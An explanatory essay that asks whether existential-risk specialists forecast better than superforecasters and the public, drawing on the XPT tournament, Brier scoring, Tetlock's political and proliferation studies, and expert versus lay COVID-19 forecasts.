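# Are Existential Risk Experts More Reliable Than the Public, and How Much Should Their Consensus Count?

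## Who the experts are and what it means to be reliable

Existential risk is the chance of an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. The usual candidates are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, advanced artificial intelligence (AI), extreme climate change and asteroid impacts. Researchers in universities, think tanks and AI laboratories study these threats, and other people use their estimates to argue about policy or decide where to give money. Because humanity has never suffered such an event, nobody can check the estimates against past outcomes. It is therefore an open question whether studying the subject makes a person's judgement of it more accurate, and how much weight outsiders should give to the specialists' consensus.

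The most systematic collection of estimates comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were specialists in existential risk or in one of its sources, and the rest were superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median domain expert (a specialist in one source of risk, such as nuclear weapons) put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The institute also asked 912 college graduates for a percentage, and their median answer was 5%. When a follow-up survey showed the same people examples of rare events and asked for a chance of "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million.

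In these figures, the groups' levels of alarm do not follow a simple order from least to best informed. On the percentage scale, the graduates' estimate is close to the domain experts', while the superforecasters' differs from both. On the "1 in X" scale, the graduates' estimate is far below those of the other two groups. Changing the format changed the graduates' answer by a factor of 750,000, whereas domain experts and superforecasters differ by a factor of six.

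### Existential risk, extinction and catastrophe

The tournament's questions covered two events that are measurable in principle. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that extinction meant a fall in the human population below 5,000, and catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humans within five years. Neither is quite the same as an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) contains the most widely quoted personal estimates of existential risk, defines the term as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which is broader than extinction.

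Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, lists cases in which humanity survives but loses most of what it might have achieved. A nuclear war might leave a small population at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never re-emerging. An oppressive regime might use new technology to take permanent control of the world. Climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support. Conversely, a pandemic that killed 10% of humanity would be a catastrophe in the tournament's sense, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt within a century.

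Forecasters who define a risk differently can seem to disagree about how likely it is. Ord put the total risk at about one in six, and the superforecasters put extinction at 1%, but Ord was estimating a broader event than extinction and was looking ahead to 2120. Some of the gap must come from these differences, though nobody can say how much. Definitions of milder disasters vary too. *Extinction of the human species* notes that one well-known proposal counts 10 million deaths as a global catastrophe, while another sets the threshold at 10% of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people today. The Second World War easily meets the first threshold but falls well short of the second.

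Forecasts are easier to score under the narrow definitions, which rely on a head count. Greaves points out that if a world dictatorship took power, an observer at the time could not be certain whether it was permanent. If the definition depends on the value actually lost, the observer therefore could not be certain whether an existential catastrophe had occurred. A forecast of such an event might still be impossible to score long afterward. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, recalls in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that his team spent about six months on definitions because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered everything from public annoyance to human extinction.

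### Who counts as an expert

The word "expert" covers people who know quite different things. A domain expert knows one source of danger in detail, for example how a pathogen spreads, how a nuclear command system could fail, or what the newest AI models can do. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament's domain experts as people from academic departments, research laboratories and think tanks. They are most worth listening to where a field is changing fast and outsiders have not yet heard about the latest developments. But every participant answered the core questions on all the major threats, so a nuclear specialist was a domain expert on one question and close to an interested amateur on the next. The 6% figure for extinction from any cause therefore combines answers from a group in which most people had studied only part of the problem.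 The groups of experts on single threats were also small, with about thirty people for AI and about ten for nuclear weapons.

General existential risk researchers study long-run threats to humanity. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, describe a community of a few dedicated institutes, along with scholars who deliberately align their work with the same goal. These researchers plausibly add a view of the whole chain of events. On Beard and colleagues' account, a global catastrophe usually needs a triggering event, a collapse that spreads the damage through connected systems, and a failure to respond in time. A virologist may know a great deal about the trigger but very little about food supply or government after it. Because general researchers cover so much, they depend on other people's estimates. After reviewing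 67 published estimates across 13 kinds of hazard, Beard and colleagues concluded that the community often repeats poorly made estimates when sounder ones exist.

All the scientists in a field form a third population, much bigger than the other two, and most of them have never tried to estimate the chance of extinction. They can still catch errors that a specialist in catastrophe would miss. For example, one estimate of how often supervolcanoes erupt circulates widely among existential risk researchers, but it is higher than most of the alternatives and many volcanologists consider it pessimistic. A headline about what "AI experts" believe could refer to thousands of machine-learning researchers or to a few dozen people who work on AI catastrophe, and the two groups may not agree.

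Superforecasters are experts in forecasting, and the title implies no particular subject knowledge. They earned it through measured results on questions such as who would win a foreign election or what the price of gold would be, usually with an answer due within a year or two. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) puts them at about 1.5% of a group of people who had volunteered for forecasting. They plausibly know better than specialists how often things of a given kind happen, how often alarming stories come to nothing, and how to turn a vague impression into a number. Whether this skill carries over to technical subjects and horizons of eighty years is unknown. Hadshar calls the evidence limited, and Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, acknowledge limits on what even skilled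 forecasters can do with rare or unprecedented events.

The public serves mainly as the standard of comparison. If specialists cannot beat an educated person who has given the matter ten minutes, there is little reason to defer to them. (College graduates who fill in online surveys are of course not the whole public, and the less educated majority hardly appears in this evidence.)

### Reliability and how to score it

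Reliability is how close someone's judgements tend to come to the truth, and it makes sense only as a comparison with other people on a particular kind of question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 38 tournament questions, all of them short-run. Domain experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on these, and both were much more accurate than the educated public. Even the most reliable group can be wrong, and Karger warns Rodriguez and Harris against assuming that the true risk of extinction lies somewhere between the experts' figure and the superforecasters', since both could be too high or both too low.

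Accuracy in forecasting has two parts, calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the things they call 70% likely occur. In a town where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet. A better forecaster, also calibrated, says 90% on half the mornings and 10% on the others, and it rains on nine in ten of the first group and one in ten of the second.

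The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, rewards both abilities. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), and lower scores are better. Suppose one person gives a candidate an 80% chance of winning an election, another gives 60%, and the candidate wins. Their scores are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If the candidate had lost, they would have scored 0.64 and 0.36, so the bolder forecaster scores better when right and worse when wrong. In the rainy town, the forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 and the better one scores 0.09.

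A single election provides very little evidence about which person is more reliable. If the true chance of victory was 70%, both forecasters were off by ten points, and over many such elections both would average 0.22. Someone who said 70% every time would average 0.21. When the true chance is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². The first term comes from luck in the event itself, which no skill can remove. The second is the penalty for misjudging the chance. It disappears only when the forecast equals the true probability, so forecasters have no reason to report anything other than what they believe.

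Scores from different sets of questions are also not comparable, because some events are inherently harder to predict than others. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* gives scores of 0.146 for the pooled forecasts of superforecasters and 0.195 for those of ordinary participants. These can be compared only if both groups answered the same questions and were scored with the same version of the formula. Some tournaments also add the squared error on the "no" side, which doubles every score.

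Measuring reliability requires known outcomes, preferably many that arrive soon. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes existential risk as a domain of extreme stakes and "slow accuracy feedback". Nobody has a Brier score for forecasts of human extinction, so any claim that specialists are more reliable about it has to rest on their performance at other tasks or on an argument for why study should help.

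### Mechanism, probability and value

Saying that experts agree about a threat may mean that they agree on how it would work, how likely it is, or how much it would matter. These are separate judgements that require different skills.

Experts can agree on how a disaster would happen and still disagree enormously about how likely it is. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk of a global pandemic from experiments that alter influenza viruses to study how they spread. One was by Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, and the other was by Ron Fouchier, a virologist who had carried out such experiments himself. Both used the same simple model, in which a worker catches the virus in the laboratory and the safety measures fail to contain it, and both multiplied the probabilities of the steps. Their results differed by a factor of more than ten million. People who agree on how an accident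 would unfold can still differ this much, because multiplication compounds their disagreements about the individual steps. If one person's estimate is ten times higher than another's at each of three steps, their results differ by a factor of a thousand. Subject knowledge was plainly not enough to settle the number here, and an outsider who heard only that the experts shared a model would have badly overestimated how much they agreed.

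Asteroid risk is easier to estimate because scientists understand what a large impact would do, and the geological and astronomical record gives some idea of how often one occurs. Karger reports that domain experts and superforecasters gave nearly identical figures for extinction from natural causes of this kind. With AI, the mechanism itself is in dispute. In Hadshar's summary of the tournament's debates, some participants cite engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains as ways an AI system could kill nearly everyone. Others reply that millions of people live in remote places and that reaching them would take a lot of resources.

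Existential risk also raises questions of value. Extinction would kill everyone alive, but Greaves shows that philosophers disagree about how bad it would be beyond that. If the goodness of the world is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives, early extinction would forfeit an immense future. The implications are less clear on views that give weight only to effects on particular people, since people who are never born can't lose anything. Theories that put relieving suffering far above promoting happiness may not count extinction as bad at all, and some writers think it would be a net gain because of what humans do to other animals. A physicist who can calculate how far soot from burning cities would cool the planet has no special authority on these questions. But the broad definition of existential risk requires such judgements, because one has to decide what humanity's potential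 is before estimating the chance of losing it.

People can also agree on what to do without agreeing on probabilities. The tournament's domain experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and its superforecasters put it at 0.38%. When the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the various threats, both groups still gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put AI second, behind nuclear weapons, only when the survey after the tournament had them imagine a world that spent nothing on these threats and had $50 billion to allocate.

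## The argument that careful thinkers are more often right

The case for listening to specialists usually starts from a general claim about study, namely that it improves judgement. People rely on this claim whenever they take a structural engineer's word about a bridge over a neighbour's. Applied to existential risk, it has four premises:

1. People who study a question hold more of the relevant evidence and arguments than people who have not studied it.
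2. Having more evidence and thinking about it for longer tends to make judgements more accurate.
3. Specialists have studied existential risk with care.
4. Nothing else about the specialists cancels the gain.

If these claims are true, a specialist is more likely to judge existential risk accurately than someone who has not studied it.

The conclusion only compares two people and leaves the size of the difference open, so it would hold even if specialists were badly wrong and everyone else slightly worse. The second premise describes only a tendency, so the argument creates a presumption that particular facts can overturn. The argument also helps little when both sides have thought carefully. The blogger Scott Alexander faced this problem in *The Extinction Tournament*. He had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. The XPT seemed to him the kind of exercise one should trust, but its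 experts and superforecasters, who had also thought hard about the question, gave far lower figures.

### The aeroplane comparison

The best-known version of the argument appeared in the New York Times. In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) asked readers to imagine boarding an aeroplane when "half the engineers who built it tell you there is a 10 percent chance" of a fatal crash. They wrote that half of the more than 700 AI researchers in a 2022 survey put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI at 10% or more. The comparison returned in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives, and Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team there, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. In *AI's extinction debate breaks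 containment* (2026), Axios explained the public alarm by imagining Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) make a more guarded claim in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports their 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. They write that familiarity with the technology puts these researchers "in a good position to make educated guesses" about its future. They also warn that the respondents may lack forecasting skill despite their expertise in AI research, so their predictions are one piece of evidence and not a reliable guide to the truth.

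Other people reject the numbers outright. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa (2023), replying to the New York Times article a day later, wrote that flight safety rests on well-understood physics and a great deal of data, whereas the AI estimates are "just made-up numbers". Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasters of AI extinction "aren't drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their hunches more credible than anyone else's. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to surveys that treat researchers as having privileged access to the truth, because asking for a probability conceals how uncertain and divided a field is.

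The aeroplane comparison combines a claim about knowledge (the engineers know more than the passengers) with a claim about what to do (nobody should accept a 10% risk). The advice not to board holds even if the estimate is much too high. A passenger who thinks the engineers exaggerate tenfold would still put the chance of dying at 1%, and would presumably stay on the ground. Boarding makes sense only if the engineers' estimate has almost nothing to do with the aircraft's actual risk. The critics believe roughly this about AI risk estimates. They go beyond calling the estimates imprecise and dispute the first claim, because they doubt that the specialists know anything relevant.

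### Often wrong and still more reliable

People often dismiss an expert's forecast on the ground that experts have been wrong before. Written out, the inference is:

- Experts have often been wrong about questions of this kind.
- Therefore their judgement on this question is no more likely to be right than anyone else's.

This is invalid, because the premise describes one record and the conclusion compares two. A valid version includes the missing record:

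- On questions of this kind, experts have been right no more often than other people.
- Past accuracy on such questions is a fair guide to this one, and nothing else separates the two groups.
- Therefore the experts are no more likely to be right on this question.

Suppose one judge is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and another on 55%. Over 100 questions the better judge makes 30 mistakes, which is plenty of material for a hostile newspaper column. The weaker judge makes 45. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on about 48 questions, and the better judge will be right on 31 or 32 of those and the weaker one on 16 or 17. A critic could therefore list sixteen cases in which the expert was wrong and the amateur was right, without inventing any of them. Yet anyone who had to follow one of the two would be right nearly twice as often, on the questions where the choice made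 a difference, by following the expert. (The example gives no comfort to people who treat a good record as proof, since the expert is still wrong three times in ten.)

How well experts do also depends on what they are compared with. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared the predictions of human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case. But as Kahneman and Klein (2009) point out in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, experienced clinicians can do worse than a formula and still do better than novices. Nobody has a tested formula for existential risk, so experts on it can only be compared with other people.

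### Objections to the premises

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the first premise because the relevant evidence may not exist. If it doesn't, years of reading would not make a specialist better informed about the risk than anyone else. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but extinction from AI has no such reference class. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these indicates whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal notes that a projection from the few deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a minute chance of extinction, but it would describe present technology and not the systems people fear.

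This is a good reason to doubt that anyone can calculate the probability, but people can still know things that bear on it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree and that past breakthroughs and disasters offer qualitative insight. Much of what specialists know concerns single steps in a chain of events, such as whether a laboratory could make a given virus or how long a country's food stocks would last without a harvest. They can at least reject some stories that would fool an outsider. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, defends numerical forecasts on the different ground that they make it possible to track who has predicted AI progress accurately. That helps with milestones due in the next few years, but it cannot show who is right about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor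 are also asking what could justify a government in restricting people's freedom, which is a higher standard than beating a layperson's guess.

The second premise is doubtful where study brings no correction. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, write that experience can provide accurate feedback only if the task is predictable. Without such feedback, a person may gain only confidence. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were nearly worthless, but his confidence persisted. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends much more on how well a person's information fits together than on its quality, so weak, overlapping evidence can produce strong conviction. A small research community whose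 members read one another's papers is clearly at risk of this.

But Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, meaning answers that come to mind without deliberate reasoning, and slow thought can remove some errors without outside feedback. In their example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. About half the undergraduates at some of the best American universities answer that the ball costs 10 cents. Checking the addition shows that this makes $1.20 and that the right answer is 5 cents. Forecasts of extinction can contain similar slips, for example when a person gives AI a higher chance of ending humanity than all causes combined. Study also does not always inflate confidence. O'Donovan and colleagues cite sociological work which predicts that people closest to a technology will be more uncertain about it than people one step removed.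 So the second premise seems safe for errors that reasoning can expose, but much less safe for facts that only observation could supply, such as how often a wholly new kind of technology escapes control.

Many people whom the press calls experts on AI risk do not satisfy the third premise. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI professionals and found that 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what its designers intend. The least familiar respondents were also the least concerned. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and familiarity with a movement's vocabulary may reflect sympathy as much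 as understanding. Still, someone who barely recognises an argument's central terms has probably not studied it carefully. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what one thing worried them most, only 3% named existential risk. This suggests that few AI researchers have made extinction their main concern, though it is consistent with surveys that report high probabilities, since a person can give extinction a 5% chance and worry more about misinformation.

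People who have studied the arguments closely may still be poor at turning them into probabilities. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. For the automation of every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same event, the date was 2116. The answers also depended on the form of the question. Respondents put the 50% point for all tasks 34 years away when they gave probabilities for fixed years, but 17 years away when they gave years for fixed probabilities. Axios reports that in the laboratories a "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, which is different from a measured frequency.

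Inexperience with probabilities is a reason to trust AI researchers less than superforecasters, but not less than the public, which has no more practice. Structured methods can also make up for part of this inexperience. Beard and colleagues recommend wider use of such methods, including the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their estimates.

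The fourth premise fails if the field attracts or keeps people for reasons that distort their answers. An earlier version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) shows how hard this is to rule out. Of the respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, 71% gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. For an extremely good outcome, the figures were 41% and 68% respectively. The paper mentions that thinking about the subject may reveal dangers, or that frightened people may think about it more. The second explanation would not by itself refute the argument, because selection cancels the gain from study only if it distorts judgement more than study improves it. Selection also affects the other side, since people who find the idea silly seldom examine it, and their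 low estimates therefore rest on little study.

### An astronomer, an astrologer and a historian

Astronomers can estimate how likely an asteroid impact is to end a civilisation, although nobody has ever observed such an impact. Narayanan and Kapoor, though very sceptical about AI, accept this case and explain the method. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls as the energy of impact rises, so they can extend the curve to larger impacts that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear weapons tests, with some assumptions from physics, indicate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. Astronomers can therefore estimate the risk with feedback only from smaller events that obey the same physics.

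An astrologer who predicts personal fortunes may also have studied for decades. Astrology has a large literature and demanding calculations, and astrologers can recognise a colleague who does it badly. An astrologer may know exactly where Mars stood when a client was born. But nobody has found a regular connection between the positions of planets at birth and what later happens to a person, so this knowledge is not evidence about the client's future. The first premise is therefore false of the astrologer, although it looks true from outside. Long study, technical difficulty, sincerity and agreement among colleagues do not make the astrologer's predictions more accurate.

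A historian asked about the next great war is harder to classify. Alliances, arms races and earlier crises do affect how wars begin, so the historian has relevant evidence that most people lack. But small accidents can redirect the course of events. Kahneman and Klein ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. They conclude from a large study, in which experts did no better than newspaper readers, that long-term political forecasting is impossible. That may be too strong an inference from one body of forecasts, but the result is good reason to distrust a historian who names the decade of the next war. The same historian could still be well worth hearing on which disputes are dangerous, or on how earlier governments misread each other in a crisis.

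Astronomers and historians, unlike astrologers, study things that are causally connected to what they predict. In astronomy, unlike history, that connection is also regular enough to learn from some cases and apply to others. These are features of the task, and talent cannot make up for their absence. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, counts a suitable task as one component of competence, alongside domain knowledge and decision-making skill. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997), a study of weather forecasters, found that accuracy differed much more between predicting temperature and predicting rain or snow than between forecasters. Kahneman and Klein think it normal for professionals to be skilled at some parts of a job and poor at others. They give the example of auditors, who may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs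 of fraud.

### Placing the specialists, one threat at a time

Specialists in natural threats are most like the astronomer. Volcanologists can date past eruptions from the rock, but very large ones are so rare that estimates of their frequency depend heavily on a few cases. Past outbreaks give some guide to how often severe natural pandemics occur, but travel, medicine and population density have changed so much that the old rates need considerable adjustment. Even the astronomer's expertise covers only the impact and the dust it raises, not what happens afterward.

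Climate specialists resemble the astronomer when they estimate how much warming a given amount of emissions will cause, because the physics is well understood and they can check their models against temperature records. How much humanity will emit depends on politics and technology, and whether severe warming would bring down states or start wars is a question for historians. An estimate of extinction from climate change depends on all of these, so a climate scientist who gives one is speaking partly outside their field.

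Expertise on nuclear war is similarly uneven. Physicists and climate modellers can say a lot about what the weapons would do, and they can test parts of their models against large fires and volcanic eruptions. Whether a war will start depends on how a few governments act under pressure, and there has been no nuclear exchange to learn from. Specialists know the near misses and the command procedures, so they can describe how a war could begin better than outsiders can, but they may be only slightly better at estimating the probability of one by 2100.

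Forecasting engineered pandemics is less like astronomy than forecasting natural ones is, because it depends on people's intentions as well as on biology. Virologists can judge whether a technique would work, and records of laboratory accidents give some idea of how often containment fails. But estimates of how many people would want to release a pathogen capable of ending humanity, and how capable they would be, are largely guesswork. Lipsitch and Inglesby disagreed enormously with Fouchier even though they were considering only accidents, not deliberate release.

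AI specialists seem to have relevant evidence for their forecasts, though critics sometimes write as if they had none. The systems researchers build and test are the likely ancestors of the ones they fear, so how present systems behave is at least some evidence about how later ones will. But no one knows how much of that evidence will carry over to far more capable systems. The specialists are in a similar position to a historian asked about a war that countries might fight with weapons nobody has yet built. Their claim to deference is strongest on what current systems can do and what the next few years may bring, and weakest on the probability of extinction by 2100.

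## How experts compare with laypeople where predictions can be scored

Researchers have scored specialists' forecasts of elections, epidemics and the spread of nuclear weapons, usually alongside forecasts by people who knew less about the subject. None of these outcomes is much like human extinction, but the scores show how far specialist knowledge has improved forecasts in these fields and which other forecasters specialists tend to beat.

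### Political experts, outsiders and students

The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reported on almost twenty years of political and economic forecasts. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) reports that he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, on subjects including the stability of multi-ethnic states and the growth of emerging markets. Collins, in a piece also titled *Expert Political judgment*, explains that each question offered three outcomes, for example that a government would lose ground at the next election, hold its position or strengthen it. Participants divided ten points among the outcomes according to how likely each seemed. Usually one to five years later, Tetlock compared these probabilities with what happened.

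Participants forecast events both inside and outside their own fields, so a specialist on the Soviet Union might also forecast events in Canada as a well-read amateur. Tetlock found that working within their own field made little difference to their accuracy. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) later wrote in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that experts working in their own domains struggled to outperform "trespassers from other fields". Subject knowledge was the main difference between the two groups. The outsiders were still highly educated professionals, however, so the result shows only that detailed knowledge of a region added little to the general competence that everyone in the sample already had.

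Tetlock also tested Berkeley undergraduates, as a stand-in for unsophisticated observers, and they did very badly. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, notes that people rarely mention them. People prefer to quote the comparison with a dart-throwing chimpanzee, meaning a forecaster who treats every outcome as equally likely. Tetlock and colleagues complain that reviewers exaggerated this comparison, and that Tetlock's book never showed experts to be no better than the chimpanzee. The benchmark is also harder to beat than it sounds. In one of Collins's examples, the options for economic growth are below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, and above 3.25%. Those ranges were chosen by someone who already knew roughly how fast economies grow, so even a forecaster who treats them as equally likely benefits from that knowledge.

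The economist Bryan Caplan raised this objection at Econlib (2005), soon after the book appeared. He warned that crackpots would misuse the findings to demand equal time for their views, and argued that experts could raise their credibility if they stopped overreaching. Tetlock has a similar worry. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, he calls it a "somewhat dangerous misreading" to cite the book as a reason for ignoring experts on Brexit.

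The experts' results against simple statistical rules are harder to excuse. One such rule is to predict whichever outcome has been most common in the past, which anyone can do without knowing much about the country. Yet specialists had trouble beating it on changes of leader, shifts in policy and economic indicators. Overconfidence is probably part of the reason, since someone who knows five reasons why a particular government might fall can easily forget how rarely governments do. Tetlock also found that habits of thought mattered more than credentials. "Foxes", who drew on many ideas and hedged, did better than "hedgehogs", who explained events with one big theory. The worst forecasts came from hedgehogs predicting the distant future in their own field. This is a concern for research on existential risk, where people often derive long-range forecasts from a single theoretical argument.

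### Estimates of a new pandemic

Specialists did better at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 British laypeople, almost all between 7 and 12 April 2020. They recruited the experts through social media and accepted epidemiologists, statisticians, mathematical modellers, virologists and clinicians. Each participant estimated four quantities for the end of that year and, for each, gave a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true value. The table shows the median estimates. The numerate laypeople are the 524 who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test.

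| Quantity | Outcome | Experts | Numerate laypeople | All laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| UK infections | about 6.4 million | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infected, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infected, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 30 | 40 |

All three groups badly underestimated the number of deaths, and the experts were only moderately closer. The groups differed far more on infections and the fatality rate. Typical laypeople thought the virus would infect few people but kill a large share of them. Their medians of 250,000 infections and 40 deaths per thousand infections imply 10,000 deaths, while the experts' medians imply 38,000. (These totals are rough, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to another.) The laypeople's two errors partly offset each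 other, which makes their estimate of total deaths look better informed than it was. For the same reason, the similarity between college graduates' and domain experts' percentages for human extinction is weak evidence that the graduates understand the threats.

The groups differed more in the ranges they gave. If people judge their own uncertainty well, three of their four ranges should contain the true value. The experts averaged 1.8, the numerate laypeople 0.7 and all laypeople 0.5. Depending on the question, 36% to 57% of experts gave a range that contained the true value, compared with 10% to 27% of numerate laypeople and 8% to 20% of all laypeople. The experts were overconfident, but much less so than the laypeople.

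It is less clear what kind of knowledge helped the experts. Only 19 of them were epidemiologists, while 65 were statisticians, so their advantage may partly reflect quantitative training. The comparison with numerate laypeople partly addresses this, but the experts never took the numeracy test. Recchia and colleagues suggest that experts may have done well on fatality rates simply because they had seen early estimates. Scoring for three of the questions also relied on later estimates from a team at Imperial College London, whose work many of the experts presumably followed.

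Predictions of the official death count avoid this problem. The typical expert was off by a factor of 2.5, the typical numerate layperson by 3.3 and the typical layperson by 3.8. The gap between experts and numerate laypeople was statistically significant when measured in numbers of deaths, but not when measured as a ratio. Healthcare workers, whose training is less specialised, had a smaller advantage. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a British survey from March 2020, reports that they predicted the pandemic better than other respondents but were still far from the truth.

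More specialised experts still made large mistakes. On 16 and 17 March 2020, another team asked 18 American experts in infectious disease modelling how many cases the United States would have reported by 29 March. Their combined 80% range was 10,500 to 81,500. The actual count was 139,061, and 15 of the 18 experts had given no figure that high. Their range for American deaths by the end of the year contained the official total of 379,705 but was wide, from 195,000 to 1.2 million.

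Experts err in both directions, so an outsider can't correct for their errors by assuming that they always exaggerate or always play things down. Most experts underestimated COVID-19, but forecasters tended to predict too many deaths in the 2014 Ebola outbreak. A review that Recchia and colleagues cite found that only 37% of published predictions fell between half and one and a half times the actual number. Four of the seven forecasts presented as best cases were still too high.

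### Nuclear weapons and borders over twenty-five years

Existential risk researchers care about much longer periods, and Tetlock had collected a few longer-range forecasts. He asked 13 of his participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997 about slow changes in world politics, and by 2022 he and his colleagues could score the answers. Participants estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them states, would declare itself a nuclear power and carry out a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for 40 possible secessions and border changes. Fifteen people counted as experts on nuclear proliferation because it was a large part of their professional work, and nine counted as experts on borders. The rest were educated generalists, so the study includes no ordinary laypeople.

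The proliferation experts clearly did better than the generalists. Their average Brier score, a measure of error, was 0.034, about 40% lower than the generalists' 0.057. A forecaster who always predicted no change would have scored 0.08. The experts were mainly better at distinguishing countries that would test a weapon within 25 years from those that wouldn't. For countries that did, the experts had given a 72% chance on average and the generalists 52%. For countries that did not, the averages were 9% and 13%.

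A follow-up article by Tetlock and colleagues, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), uses a measure that ignores calibration. It is the chance that forecasters gave a higher probability to a country that acquired nuclear weapons than to one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. Between the 5-year and 25-year forecasts, the specialists' score fell from 0.98 to 0.97, while the generalists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. Specialist knowledge therefore became more useful relative to general knowledge as the horizon grew longer.

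Expertise did not improve predictions about borders. The specialists' Brier score was 0.097 and the generalists' was 0.092 (lower is better), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups were also less accurate on longer-range forecasts, with sorting scores falling from 0.86 at five years to 0.75 at twenty-five.

The political scientist Daniel Treisman, commenting on the study, attributed the contrast to differences in what he calls causal regularity. A state that wants nuclear weapons needs the technical means and a strong motive, and a specialist can check for both. Borders move for many local reasons, so someone who understands secession in Spain may know very little about Sudan. Treisman expects expertise to help most when causes are regular enough for specialists to predict outcomes but not so regular that everyone can.

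Etel Solingen, another commentator, suggested that generalists had relied too much on a simple theory in which insecure states seek their own nuclear weapons. The country forecasts partly support this. Generalists gave Taiwan a 7% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons within 25 years, while specialists gave it 1%. For Saudi Arabia, the figures were 14% and 6%. But specialists were slightly more wrong about Iran, giving it a 52% chance while generalists gave it 46%.

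Tetlock and colleagues had expected the specialists to exaggerate the risk of proliferation, because more nuclear states would make their work look more important. Instead, the specialists overestimated proliferation less than the generalists did. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. This is only one field, but it shows that people who study a danger for a living can be less alarmist about it than people who don't.

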